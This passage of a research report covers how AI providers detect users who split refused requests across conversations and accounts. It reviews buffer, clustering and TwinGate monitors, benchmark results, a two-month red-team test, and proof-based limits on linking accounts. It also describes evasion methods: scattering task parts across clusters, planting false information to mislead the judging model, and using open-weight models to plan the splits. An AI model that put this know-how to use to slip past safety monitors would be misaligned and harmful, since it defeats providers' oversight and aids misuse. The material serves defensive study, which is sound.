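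The detection test mixed parts of these questions with parts of similar questions that models almost always answer. Both groups concern the same subjects, which makes them harder to tell apart than questions on different subjects. Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 60% for the split questions, little better than guessing, and 71% for jailbreaks. Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 76% and 89%.

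The researchers then gave the monitor a user's history of 10 to 400 requests. A rolling window of the most recent requests, up to about 100, worked well when half of an attacker's requests were harmful. It failed when the attacker also sent many ordinary requests, because these pushed the harmful ones out of the window.

An alternative to a window of recent requests is a buffer that keeps the 30 requests with the highest suspicion scores, regardless of when the user sent them. Suppose a user asks 12 suspicious questions and then 300 ordinary ones. A window of the last 100 requests contains none of the 12, while the buffer contains all of them if they score higher than the rest. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful.

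| Model | AUC for split questions, one request at a time | AUC with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, trained on similar attacks | 76% | 79% |
| Llama 3 70B, a larger general-purpose model | 71% | 86% |

The larger model gained much more from the buffer, which suggests that a monitor needs both the right stored requests and the ability to work out how they fit together.

Even with the buffer, ordinary requests made detection harder and could raise the false-positive rate considerably for every model tested. One reason may be that every user has 30 requests that look more suspicious than the rest, even if all of them are harmless. The parts of a well-split task may score no higher than the 30 most suspicious of a medical student's 400 questions.

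### Clustering requests from many accounts

A buffer for each user fails if the user has several accounts. The 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues therefore groups requests by subject, whichever account they come from. This is roughly what graph methods do with payments, except that the links are similarities between requests instead of transfers of money.

In one study, a model divided a hacking exercise among agents on separate accounts, and none of the agents knew the overall aim. At modest false-positive rates, a stateless monitor, which judges each conversation separately, caught almost every attack that stayed within one conversation but only about 20% of these distributed ones.

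The stateful monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. **Score.** A language model gives the request and the conversation so far a suspicion score s between 0 and 1.
2. **Embed.** Software converts the conversation into an embedding e.
3. **Assign.** The monitor calculates e · c for the centre c of every existing cluster and picks the highest. If even this similarity is too low, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the nearest one, and the centre moves slightly towards it.
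4. **Add up.** The monitor adds the k highest scores in the cluster and checks whether the total exceeds a threshold θ. The cluster must also contain at least k earlier entries above a minimum score.
5. **Escalate.** If the cluster passes both tests, or the new request is itself highly suspicious, a language model reads the most suspicious conversations in the cluster together. It then allows or refuses the request.

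Suppose a firm that sells essays uses four accounts on the school's tutoring assistant, while an ordinary pupil uses a fifth. A stateless monitor refuses any request with a score of 0.8 or more. The stateful monitor starts a new cluster if the similarity is below 0.7. It adds up the top three scores (k = 3) and escalates if the total reaches 1.5 and three earlier requests scored at least 0.4.

| Account | Request | Score | Similarity to nearest cluster | Top-three total | Result |
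|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Outline of an essay on ambition in *Macbeth* | 0.4 | No clusters yet | 0.4 | Answered |
| B | Help with a chemical equation | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.1 | Answered |
| C | Opening paragraph on ambition in *Macbeth* | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.9 | Answered |
| D | Paragraph on Lady Macbeth's ambition | 0.5 | 0.84 | 1.4 | Answered |
| E | Closing paragraph on Macbeth's ambition | 0.6 | 0.90 | 1.6 | Escalated |

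No score reaches 0.8, so a stateless monitor would let all five requests through. The stateful monitor puts the chemistry question in its own cluster and escalates the fifth request. The language model can then detect that accounts A, C, D and E have asked for parts of one essay. But by then the firm already has an outline and two paragraphs.

Four classmates with the same homework might produce the same cluster. The language model is instructed to treat similar evidence from several sessions as stronger than repetition within one session, which could count against the students. It is also instructed to allow isolated, educational or defensive requests, and not to refuse merely because someone mentions a software vulnerability.

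Clustering keeps the monitor fast. If 100,000 stored conversations form 2,000 clusters, the monitor compares each new request with 2,000 cluster centres instead of 100,000 conversations. Only a small share of requests reach the last step, so about 99% have almost no extra delay.

The researchers mixed attacks from 50 hacking exercises into a much larger number of benign conversations, and repeated the test five times with different benign samples. All the traffic was simulated, and the benign part came from existing records of coding agents and web chats. In the table, recall is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false-positive rate is the share of benign conversations with a refusal.

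| Benign conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateless | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful, several settings | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | Stateless | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateless, more sensitive | About 85% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful, more sensitive | 85.0% | 4.30% |

With 100 benign conversations for every harmful one, the stateful monitor caught about 11 percentage points more attacks at the same false-positive rate. When set to catch 85% of attacks, it wrongly refused fewer than half as many benign conversations. It also acted sooner, reducing the researchers' measure of delay from 37.2 to 25.4 harmful steps.

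The improvement is useful but modest. With 50 exercises per run, 11 percentage points is a difference of five or six exercises. One version of the test had 27,200 benign conversations and 272 harmful ones, so a false-positive rate of 1.47% would mean about 400 wrongful refusals.

Brown and colleagues report that the stateful monitor's advantage over the stateless one narrows as benign traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the results for 10 and 100 benign conversations use different false-positive rates. It does show that the stateful monitor's task gets harder, since when it caught roughly 85% of attacks, its false-positive rate was about 3% with 10 benign conversations and 4.3% with 100. More traffic probably means more innocent requests that resemble an attack and end up in the same cluster. A real provider would have far more than 100 ordinary conversations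 for every harmful one.

### The two-month test

Six people also spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. The testers, who were among the paper's authors, had more information than a real attacker would, because they could check the suspicion score and cluster of each request after sending it. They could also start again with an empty record.

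The researchers found two weaknesses. First, superficial changes in names and vocabulary could scatter an attack over several neighbouring clusters, so that no cluster's total rose quickly enough. They then had the monitor examine a group of related clusters rather than only the nearest. Second, ambiguous requests stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused false alarms. The final version removes duplicates and passes on only the most suspicious entries.

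The monitor caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within one conversation. It also caught 528 of 644 sessions (82%) in which testers planted false information to mislead the language model that makes the final decision. Banks don't face this risk when they add up a customer's deposits, because the calculation doesn't rely on a model that text can mislead.

These rates come from several versions of a monitor that the researchers were still improving, so they don't show how well the final version would perform against new attackers. The researchers acknowledge that someone who puts enough effort into disguising the parts can still evade it.

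### Training a model to match the parts

Clustering requests by ordinary embeddings works only if the parts of a task resemble each other. Requests for an outline and a closing paragraph both mention *Macbeth*, but the parts of another task might have no subject in common. TwinGate, the monitor by Sun and colleagues, uses an embedding model trained to place parts of the same task close together even when their subjects differ. It uses only the text of the requests, without any account information.

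The training data included harmful requests, the parts into which three different models had split them, and a large number of benign requests. For each harmful request or part i, the training procedure tries to reduce

Lᵢ = the average over p of −ln [exp(zᵢ · zₚ / κ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zᵢ · zⱼ / κ)]

Here z is the embedding of a request, p stands for each other text with the same harmful aim, j stands for every other text in the batch, and κ is a constant that controls how sharply the procedure separates them. If a batch has one matching part and one benign request, and κ is 1, similarities of 0.2 with the match and 0.6 with the benign request give an L of about 0.91. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.1, L falls to about 0.37.

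The procedure pulls together harmful texts with the same aim, but uses benign requests only to push harmful ones away. Detection became much worse when the researchers treated both kinds alike. It also became worse when they left the complete harmful request out of the training data. The complete request helps bring its parts together because each part has some connection to it, even though the parts may have little to do with each other.

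TwinGate first uses an ordinary embedding model to check whether someone has already made almost the same request. If so, it repeats its earlier decision, which protects the many users who ask the same innocent question. If the request is new, TwinGate embeds it with a specially trained model, compares the result with the embeddings of all earlier requests, and blocks the request if any of them is close enough.

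The researchers built a dataset of more than 3.6 million texts, with 8,681 harmful aims, and tested TwinGate on aims that were not in its training data. It blocked at least one part in more than 76% of the attacks, with a false-positive rate below 0.2%. The researchers used the same three models to split both the harmful aims and the benign tasks, so TwinGate couldn't succeed just by recognising how those models write. It did only slightly worse on parts written by a model whose output they had left out of the training data.

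TwinGate can't catch the first part of an attack, because there is nothing earlier to match it with. On average it first intervened at part 2.65, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. Requiring two or three earlier matches would in principle protect innocent users better, but at a similar false-positive rate, recall fell from 77% to 73% with two matches and to 51% with three.

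The size of a monitor's memory determines how slowly an attacker must work to escape detection, as the length of the window does at a bank. One of the graphics processors in TwinGate could store about six million requests. At 1,000 requests per second, the rate in one test, it would fill up in about 100 minutes. A provider could buy more hardware, and merging similar entries let TwinGate keep most of its accuracy when its memory could hold only a quarter of the traffic. But 100 minutes is far shorter than the weeks or months over which banks add up deposits.

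### Do the results hold on other data?

The sequential monitor is the only one of these that other researchers have tested on several kinds of data, with mixed results. In October 2026, Pramod and colleagues released a benchmark of about 6,200 conversations between users, agents and software tools. They took 582 harmful and 583 benign split tasks from DecomposedHarm and had the model Gemma 4 write the agent's replies and the tools' output.

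On these conversations, a monitor with one of the original DecomposedHarm prompts caught 94% of the harmful tasks at a false-positive rate of no more than 10%, close to the 93% in the original study. A monitor that read the whole conversation with a newer prompt caught 96%, compared with 78% for one that read only the agent's current message. Context therefore helped, even with small, cheap models. But the retest used tasks from the same source as the original study, and a provider is unlikely to accept wrongly flagging one in ten harmless conversations.

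Sun and colleagues found that a similar monitor flagged more than 10% of benign requests in the TwinGate data, nearly 100 times TwinGate's rate at the same recall. The data may have put the monitor at a disadvantage, because its designers intended it to follow one person's conversation, whereas TwinGate's test stream mixed requests from many users with no record of who sent each one.

The false-positive rates from these studies are also not directly comparable, because Sun and colleagues measure them per request, while the 2026 clustering study and the October benchmark measure them per conversation. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.2% of requests at random, someone who sends 100 requests has about an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block.

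The October benchmark also includes prompt injection, in which a harmful instruction reaches the agent through an email or web page rather than from the user. On these attacks, the monitor with one of the original prompts had an AUC of 51%, no better than guessing. A monitor that judged the agent's actions instead of the conversation's content reached 98.5%, and on split tasks it did almost as well as the best monitor. The failure matters less for detecting evasive users, because the user is not the attacker in a prompt injection, but it shows that a monitor can work on one kind of attack and fail on another.

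Timing was a problem for all the monitors on split tasks. Pramod and colleagues counted a monitor's timing as correct only if its first flag came between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. The best monitor did this in 50% of harmful conversations, and the one with 96% recall did it in only 17%. Most of the other first flags came too early, often during preparation. An early flag may interrupt someone who has done nothing harmful yet, but it could still be useful if it only prompts the provider to watch the account more closely.

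The researchers also created versions of the conversations in which the agent refuses at the first harmful step. With most of the models tested, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these versions. The benchmark counts these flags as errors because there is nothing left to block, but they would be useful evidence for a provider looking for users who reword refused requests.

The BSD buffer, the clustering monitor and TwinGate have not been comparably tested on each other's data. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026) provides a public benchmark that could be a basis for such a test. It covers 26 types of attack spread over many sessions. A monitor that reads each session separately cannot detect the attacks in twelve of the benchmark's scenarios.

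## What if the requests come from accounts that cannot be linked?

Monitors that work across accounts look for requests that resemble each other. If someone spreads a task over several accounts and the parts have little in common, the provider may have no evidence that the parts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) works out how well any monitor could do in that situation. The results are much less encouraging than those from the earlier work on TwinGate, which Bowen Sun also led.

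### Who asks and who combines the answers

Sun and colleagues use the term "linkable group" for a set of requests that the service can connect through something such as a shared account, payment card or network address. They use "access coalition" for a person or team that receives a set of answers and can combine them.

The harm depends on who combines the answers (the access coalition), but the provider can observe only which accounts can be linked (the linkable groups). One person with four unconnected accounts is a single coalition that appears as four linkable groups. When a reseller serves a dozen unrelated customers through one account, the provider sees one linkable group, although it contains a dozen coalitions.

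The argument applies to tasks that meet three conditions. The service refuses the task when someone asks for it directly. The user can't complete it with a model they run themselves. And the task divides into parts that a monitor should allow when it checks each one separately.

### Identical records, different outcomes

Suppose a school's tutoring assistant won't write an essay on *Macbeth*. Three accounts each ask it an acceptable question: one about Lady Macbeth's motives, one about quotations on ambition, and one about how to organise an essay. Either three pupils asked one question each, or one pupil asked all three and combined the answers.

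1. The assistant's records are the same in both worlds. They contain the same words, accounts, times and technical details.
2. When the first question arrives, the monitor has the same information in both worlds, so it makes the same decision. If the monitor uses random numbers, we can suppose that it draws the same ones.
3. That decision becomes part of the record, which is still the same in both worlds. The monitor therefore makes the same decision about the second question, and then about the third.
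4. If it allows all three, the single pupil gets the essay. If it blocks any of them, it wrongs one of the three pupils in the other world.

More computing power doesn't help, because the monitor would still be working from the same records, whether it calculated embeddings, scored the requests or drafted the answers and inspected them. A better model may assess more accurately what each answer would provide, but not who will combine it with others.

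### How many innocent users must a monitor block?

The monitor can still stop the essay by refusing one of the three questions to everyone. Suppose that in a month 20 innocent pupils ask how to organise an essay, 12 ask for the quotations and 8 ask about Lady Macbeth. Refusing the question about Lady Macbeth wrongs the fewest pupils, eight. If the monitor tosses a coin at the start of the month and refuses that question only on heads, it wrongs four pupils on average and stops the essay half the time.

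Sun and colleagues prove that no monitor can do better if the cheat's requests are indistinguishable from the innocent ones and nobody tries again after a refusal. The lowest possible success rate for the attacker is

success rate = 1 − B/D

where B is the average number of innocent requests that the monitor blocks. D is the number it would have to block to stop the attack every time, which is 8 in this example. With several forbidden tasks, D is the sum of the cheapest option for each, as long as the tasks have no parts in common.

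In the researchers' data, D was 1,998 out of 11,393 innocent requests, or 17.5%. A monitor that may block only 1% of innocent requests therefore cannot reduce the success rate on the least protected task below about 94%. This limit applies even to a monitor with unlimited computing power that knows exactly what every request would provide.

### When innocent users are recognisable

The ideal monitor does much better if innocent users keep using accounts it recognises while the attacker uses new ones. It can then refuse one necessary part of each task to new accounts. In the most favourable arrangement of the data, this stopped every attack and blocked only 0.8% of innocent requests, or about one request per task across the 91 tasks.

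If the innocent users also use new accounts, having a new account doesn't help identify the attacker, and the figure returns to 17.5%. The researchers tried 800 random arrangements between these extremes. With wrongful blocks limited to 1%, the attacker's median success rate was 80%.

Even in the favourable case, with the same 1% limit, the attacker's success rate rises from zero to 37% when everyone can try twice and to 92% when everyone can try 16 times. The rise is partly due to counting each refusal separately, so that an innocent user who is refused 16 times counts as 16 wrongful blocks. If a provider instead counts the people it never serves, extra attempts don't help the attacker against the ideal monitor. They still help against real monitors, which may refuse a request once and allow a similar one later. Each decision also shows the attacker what the monitor allows, without showing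 the provider whether it blocked the right person.

### Ten policies, 91 tasks

Sun and colleagues tested these limits on artificial hacking tasks in an isolated environment. They started with 500 tasks and used nine to develop their procedure. Of the other 491, they kept the 262 that a user could complete by splitting them into separate requests. They then selected the 91 tasks for which they had at least ten innocent versions of every necessary request, each asking for the same piece of software in a harmless context. This gave them 365 attack requests and 11,393 matched innocent ones. They also collected 1.5 million ordinary requests on other subjects.

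A policy could wrongly block at most 1% of the matched requests and 0.5% of the unrelated ones. The table shows the results for 21 tasks held back for the final test, with one attempt at each part.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched requests wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% |
| Granite Guardian, a safety classifier | 100% | 0% |
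| TwinGate | 100% | 0% |
| Clusters of similar requests | 100% | 0% |
| Language model with a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% |
| Language model with descriptions of forbidden tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% |
| Language model with a list of what each request provides | 100% | 0% |
| Comparison with 365 known parts | 93.9% | 1.42% |
| Exact knowledge of which part each request provides | 0% | 22.34% |

All ten policies stayed within the limit for unrelated requests. Of those that also met the 1% limit, the running summary performed best, but it stopped fewer than 3% of attacks. The researchers also tested 23 other tasks, from families they hadn't used to develop the defences. On these tasks, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt against policies within both limits, and all of them succeeded when the attacker could try twice.

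Five of the eight scoring methods separated requests for a necessary part from unrelated requests with an AUC of about 97% to 99%. But at the settings that met both limits, no policy was reliably more likely to block an attack request than an innocent request for the same thing.

The last policy in the table had perfect information about what each request provided. When it counted parts across all users, it stopped every attack but also blocked more than a fifth of the matched requests. When it counted them separately for each account, it blocked no requests, so it stopped no attacks. A hypothetical monitor that also had information about who would combine the answers could stop every attack without wrongly blocking any requests.

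### How realistic is this?

The two-worlds argument rules out certainty, but a monitor only has to be right often enough. Three strangers could ask complementary questions within an hour, but if that rarely happens, the timing is evidence that the questions share a source. The clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues caught about two-thirds of distributed attacks because the parts of an attack often keep traces of their common aim. The innocent traffic in their test came from ordinary coding and web tasks, so an unusual subject was also a clue. Sun and colleagues removed that clue by including innocent users who wanted exactly the same parts as the attacker.

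Their version of the clustering monitor also used a much smaller language model to judge the clusters, so its failure in the table doesn't show that the original would have failed completely. All four policies that relied on a language model used this small one because the researchers found a larger one too expensive. The perfect-information policy is better evidence, since no language model could add to its information about what the requests provide.

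The results depend heavily on how many innocent users need the same parts. When the researchers included only one matched request for each attack request, the running summary cut the attacker's success rate to about 40% at the first attempt, within both limits, though it rose to 84% with five attempts. If only attackers ever ask for a necessary part, the provider can refuse it to everyone without wronging innocent users. Some dangerous tasks may have such a part, but the provider has to know which part it is.

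A 1% limit on matched requests may also be too strict for a very dangerous subject. If one in 1,000 innocent requests asks for something that also forms part of a forbidden task, a monitor that blocked 22.34% of those would wrongly block only about one in 4,500 innocent requests overall. But the same researchers and engineers might meet those refusals every week.

The data have other weaknesses. Models wrote the matched requests, and no public records show how innocent users' requests are spread across accounts. All the matched requests began with the same 162 characters. Four of the monitors read only the first 400 characters of a request, which often left out the actual question. When the researchers removed the opening and rescored the requests, the monitors could barely distinguish attack requests from innocent ones, with AUCs between about 49% and 54%.

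### Checking who opens an account

The provider may not be able to tell from the requests alone who combines the answers, so it needs other evidence. Payment data can help, as when Anthropic found distillation accounts that shared payment methods, but free accounts may have no payment data. A shared card can also link employees whose work is unrelated.

An identity check can provide a stronger link. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, the company may ask for an original government-issued identity document and a selfie before it allows access to certain models or features. Each person can verify only one account or organisation, so a user who wanted four verified accounts would need four people's documents. Businesses may also have to provide a registration or tax number, which OpenAI can compare with official records.

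Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes similar checks for "a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Anthropic's verification partner, Persona, holds the documents and selfies.

Neither company checks everyone. A user whom OpenAI doesn't approve keeps their existing access. Checking only some users makes sense for protecting a few powerful features, but it does little against fragmentation, because a person who splits a task well needs only answers that an ordinary account can get.

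Banks check identities much more widely. In the US, a bank must collect a new customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number, and verify who they are. These checks confirm who holds an account but not whose money passes through it, so launderers get around them by recruiting or hiring smurfs. The three people who bought cheques for Waldemar Ratzlaf, for example, could all have shown genuine identification.

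A hired account holder would create the same problem for an AI provider, even if each person could verify only one account. The provider would also have less to investigate afterwards. A money mule usually has to pass the money on, which can leave a record at a bank, but a hired account holder can copy the model's answer and pass it on without the provider having any record of where it went.

### A price for new accounts

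A provider could also make new accounts harder to open by requiring a deposit, a waiting period or a minimum purchase. At $5 per account, the roughly 24,000 accounts in the distillation campaigns that Anthropic reported in February 2026 would have cost $120,000, but someone who spreads ten questions over ten accounts would pay only $50. A price high enough to deter that person would also deter many honest users.

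A provider could instead make new accounts wait a month before they can get answers on the most sensitive subjects. This would give the provider time to observe them without affecting established users. It would resemble the favourable case in Sun and colleagues' analysis only if most innocent people who need those answers already have established accounts.

### Vetted access

Programmes for vetted users can move innocent specialists into accounts that the provider recognises. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) explains that wider access requires more confidence in who is using the model, which systems they are targeting, and whether they have permission. The provider often can't establish this from the request alone, because a security tester and an attacker may need the same software.

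As of late November 2026, OpenAI offers two levels of vetted access in its security programme, Daybreak. Both make its models refuse less:

- **Daybreak Blue** is for defensive work such as analysing malicious software. Individuals and organisations can apply.
- **Daybreak Red** is for authorised attacks on a client's or the user's own systems, and gives access to specialised models. Individuals can't apply for it. GPT-6 Cyber, one of the specialised models, requires a separate approval.

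Applicants may have to describe their organisation and their planned work. Paying for a subscription doesn't guarantee approval. In September, about 2,000 organisations and workspaces had approval, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is*.

Anthropic has a similar scheme, the *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three levels since October 6, 2026, and is open to paying customers but not to free users. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that only vetted organisations can use that model, although the publicly available Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model. Vetting therefore determines who gets the version with fewer restrictions, while everyone else can still send requests to the same underlying model.

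OpenAI lets vetted organisations use its general models for legitimate biology research that its safeguards might otherwise restrict. It also has a specialised life sciences model, which eligible organisations worldwide have been able to apply for since September 11, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate application route for academic laboratories at US universities.

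In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, the security blogger Helton compares Anthropic's scheme with banks' "know your customer" rules. Banks work out what activity to expect from a customer and examine riskier customers more closely. Similarly, an AI provider that knows a laboratory studies flu vaccines can notice when the laboratory starts asking about something unrelated.

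Vetting also helps the provider judge requests from unvetted accounts. If nearly all professional security testers have joined the programme, an unknown account that asks for a tester's tools is less likely to be innocent. The provider can then refuse more such requests without blocking many professionals, though students and hobbyists may still want the same help. Nobody applies for vetted access to ask an ordinary programming question, so vetting won't reveal much about a task split entirely into questions of that kind.

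The vetting itself can fail. In 2026 OpenAI found a fault in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected individuals and asked them to reapply. It also required individual members to use a physical security key by September 1, which makes it harder for someone else to take over an approved account but doesn't stop the owner from using it on another person's behalf.

OpenAI also adjusts its safeguards for accounts outside these programmes. *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that GPT-6 Astra refuses a broader range of risky security requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk. OpenAI's monitoring systems also use more context for those accounts. This could stop someone who continues on the same account after making suspicious requests, but a new account that OpenAI can't link to the old one may not inherit its risk level.

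### Controlling what users do with the output

Even without knowing who is behind a request, a provider can sometimes prevent harm by limiting what the answer can be used for. This is easiest when the model acts as an agent. In an OpenAI demonstration, GPT-5.5 refused by default to write code that exploited a published software flaw. It gave the code to a vetted user but refused to run it against a live website. Only the more specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to attack the target.

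If an agent can work only on systems that its user has proved they own, the provider doesn't have to infer the user's purpose from the request. OpenAI's rules for Daybreak limit members to systems that they own or have permission to test. Such rules are much stronger if software enforces them. For example, GPT-6 Cyber accepts API requests only from approved network addresses.

These controls are less useful for text, which a user can copy and combine outside the service. The provider could withhold more detail or delay sensitive answers for review, but that would also restrict innocent users.

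### Resellers and cloud platforms

Many people use a model through another company's app or cloud platform, so the model's developer may know the company but not the person. Conversely, a reseller may spread its customers over many accounts. Anthropic found one proxy network that controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of other customers. Such networks used both Anthropic's own API and cloud platforms. Anthropic responded with stricter checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, the types that fraudsters most often exploited.

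OpenAI's Daybreak rules forbid resale and use on behalf of outside customers. An honest software company will probably comply, but OpenAI still has to detect covert resellers.

Access through legitimate intermediaries is less consistent. OpenAI offers Daybreak on Amazon's cloud platform, Bedrock, but with GPT-5.6 models rather than its newest ones. Anthropic lets people apply for vetted access through other companies' apps that support it, but not for the level called Specialized Access. Botcrawl, a technology site, reported that OpenAI might restrict its more permissive security models for customers whose data it doesn't retain and on third-party platforms, where it knows less about the user and the purpose.

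A platform could attach a stable code to each customer's requests so that the provider could tell customers apart without learning their names. But the code would cover only one platform, so someone who used two platforms would still look like two people.

### Open-weight models

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters, so anyone can run it on their own computer without creating an account history that a provider could monitor. Some developers publish modified versions without the trained refusals. Sun and colleagues used one of these, a version of Qwen, as the attacker in their experiment. It planned how to split each task, and the provider's service received only the parts.

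Such a model doesn't need to be able to complete the task alone. In a test by Brown and colleagues, the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b solved none of a set of difficult hacking exercises by itself, but solved between 37% and 40% when it could delegate parts to GPT-5.2, which wasn't given the overall aim.

As open-weight models improve, a user needs fewer answers from a monitored service, which leaves fewer requests to link. This could happen faster if a company uses distillation to copy a restricted model's abilities and then publishes the copy. A user whose own model can do the whole task sends no requests to a provider.

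## How many innocent users would be flagged, and can evasion be told from ordinary rephrasing?

If a large provider checked all its users with one of the best monitors tested so far, nearly every flagged account would belong to an innocent user. More evidence about each account would help identify the evaders. But honest users also reword refused requests and split up their work, so much of what looks like evasion is ordinary behaviour.

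### A million accounts

Suppose a provider has a million accounts, and 100 of them belong to people evading its safeguards. These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows how common evasion is. Suppose also that its monitor does as well as the clustering monitor by Brown and colleagues, which had a recall of 65.8% and a false-positive rate of 1.47% in simulated traffic.

The monitor would catch about 66 of the 100 evaders. It would also flag 1.47% of the 999,900 innocent accounts, or about 14,700, so its precision would be

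66 ÷ (66 + 14,700) ≈ 0.45%

That is one evader for every 223 innocent users. The table shows how precision would change with a lower false-positive rate, if recall stayed the same.

| False-positive rate | Innocent accounts flagged | Evaders caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47% | 14,700 | 66 | 0.45% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 66 | 6% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 66 | 40% |

In practice, recall would fall as the provider made the monitor less sensitive. A precision of 6% would be close to the rate at large US banks, which report about 4% of their alerts.

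These figures treat 1.47% as the share of innocent accounts that the monitor flags. Brown and colleagues actually measured the share of innocent conversations, and most users have more than one. If the monitor wrongly flags a share f of innocent conversations, and its errors are independent, a user with n conversations has a

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

chance of at least one flag. For 50 conversations at 1.47%, that is about 52%. If every innocent user in the example had 50 conversations, the monitor would flag about 523,000 of them instead of 14,700.

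The errors probably wouldn't be independent, because a monitor that wrongly flags a locksmith's questions once is likely to do so again. With 50 conversations per account, the monitor would make about 735,000 false flags. If these were spread at random, they would affect 523,000 people. In the most concentrated case, they would all fall on 14,700 people, who could hardly use the service because every one of their conversations would be flagged.

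The recall figure isn't per account either. An attack that used four accounts could count as caught even if the monitor flagged only one of them.

### Adding more checks

The 1.47% already accounts for a language model's review of suspicious clusters before the monitor refuses a request. A provider could add human reviewers. Suppose they spend ten minutes on each flagged account, clear 95% of the innocent users and identify 90% of the evaders. After nearly 2,500 hours of work, about 735 innocent users and 59 evaders would still be flagged, a precision of 7.5%.

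A second team of reviewers with the same accuracy would raise precision to 59% if its mistakes were independent of the first team's. They probably wouldn't be, because both teams would read the same conversations. If a toxicologist's questions look sinister to one reviewer, they will probably look sinister to the next.

The provider could also wait for several flags before acting. In the table, each innocent user has 50 conversations and the monitor's errors are independent. Each evader has ten conversations, all part of one split task, and each conversation has about a 10% chance of being flagged. The evader's chance of at least one flag is therefore still 66%.

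| Flags required | Innocent accounts flagged | Evaders caught | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 523,000 | 66 | 0.013% |
| Two | 167,000 | 27 | 0.016% |
| Three | 37,000 | 7 | 0.020% |

Requiring three flags would spare 93% of the innocent users, but the provider would also miss almost nine in ten of the evaders it had caught, so precision would barely improve. Heavy users are part of the problem, because they have more chances to collect flags by accident. Judging accounts by the share of their conversations that are flagged would be fairer to heavy users, but it would let an evader hide among ordinary requests.

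Different kinds of evidence can be more useful than repeated flags. Each new piece of evidence changes the odds that an account belongs to an evader:

new odds = old odds × (share of evaders with the sign ÷ share of innocent users with the sign)

In the example with 14,700 innocent flags, the odds that a user is evading safeguards start at 1 to 9,999. A flag is about 45 times as common among evaders (65.8% ÷ 1.47%), so it raises the odds to about 1 to 223. To make evasion more likely than not, other evidence would have to be more than 223 times as common among evaders. Two independent signs could be enough if each were 15 times as common. But a security tester who asks about malicious software may show several signs for the same innocent reason, and then the second sign adds little.

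Signs of purpose are the obvious candidates, and American courts have decades of experience with them in structuring cases.

### Ratzlaf and the 1994 amendment

Waldemar Ratzlaf, the gambler who bought cheques of $9,500 at one bank after another, admitted doing it to avoid reports. But the law at the time punished only people who broke the rule "willfully", and he argued that this meant knowing that structuring was illegal. The trial judge told the jury that such knowledge was unnecessary, and the jury convicted him.

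In January 1994, the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the judgment by five votes to four. It held that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was unlawful, not just that he knew about the banks' duty to report and meant to avoid it.

The majority did not think structuring was so obviously wrong that anyone who did it must have known it was a crime. It pointed out that people often stay below a threshold legally. In the 1860s, the US charged a two-cent duty on cheques of $20 or more, and the Court had accepted in 1873 that someone could avoid it by writing two cheques for $10. Taxpayers could also avoid the rules on taxable gifts by giving away $10,000 on December 31 and another $10,000 the next day. The Treasury had considered making banks tell customers that structuring was illegal but withdrew the proposal, so a customer could easily have heard of the reporting rule but not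 of the ban on evading it.

The four dissenters thought that intending to evade a report was enough. They argued that someone who splits tens of thousands of dollars for that reason already knows the government regulates cash and can't claim to have had no warning. They also feared the ruling would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The majority replied that a jury could infer what defendants knew from what they did.

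After the ruling, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators hadn't collected evidence that the defendants knew structuring was illegal, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. People already convicted also went back to court.

Congress removed the word "willfully" from the structuring offence, effective September 23, 1994. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant split transactions, knew that banks must report large ones, and intended to evade the reports. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, listed these elements in *United States v. MacPherson* (2005).

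### How courts infer purpose

William MacPherson, a New York police officer who also owned rental property, made 32 cash deposits totalling $258,100 over four months, none of them above $10,000. A jury convicted him without direct evidence that he knew about the reporting rule or meant to evade it. The trial judge overturned the verdict, but the appeals court restored it.

The Second Circuit relied mainly on how much trouble he had gone to. The money appeared to be savings he had hidden from someone who was suing him, so he could have deposited it all at once. Instead, he repeatedly went to three banks in one day and deposited $9,000 at each. Of the 32 deposits, 23 were between $9,000 and $9,200. Banks had also filed reports on his earlier withdrawals, and a manager who prepared one of them testified that she normally filled out such reports in front of the customer.

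The same court, the Second Circuit, reached the opposite conclusion in *United States v. Taylor* (2016), which involved Dewey Taylor, a liquor store owner in Buffalo. Prosecutors relied on seven occasions over 20 months when he split more than $10,000 in cash into smaller deposits. But he usually handed both deposits to the same cashier within minutes, and the credit union's policy was to add them together and file a report. He also made 17 single deposits of more than $10,000 in the same period, including two of $10,100. The court ruled that no rational jury could find a pattern of evasion, although it upheld Taylor's conviction for a cocaine conspiracy.

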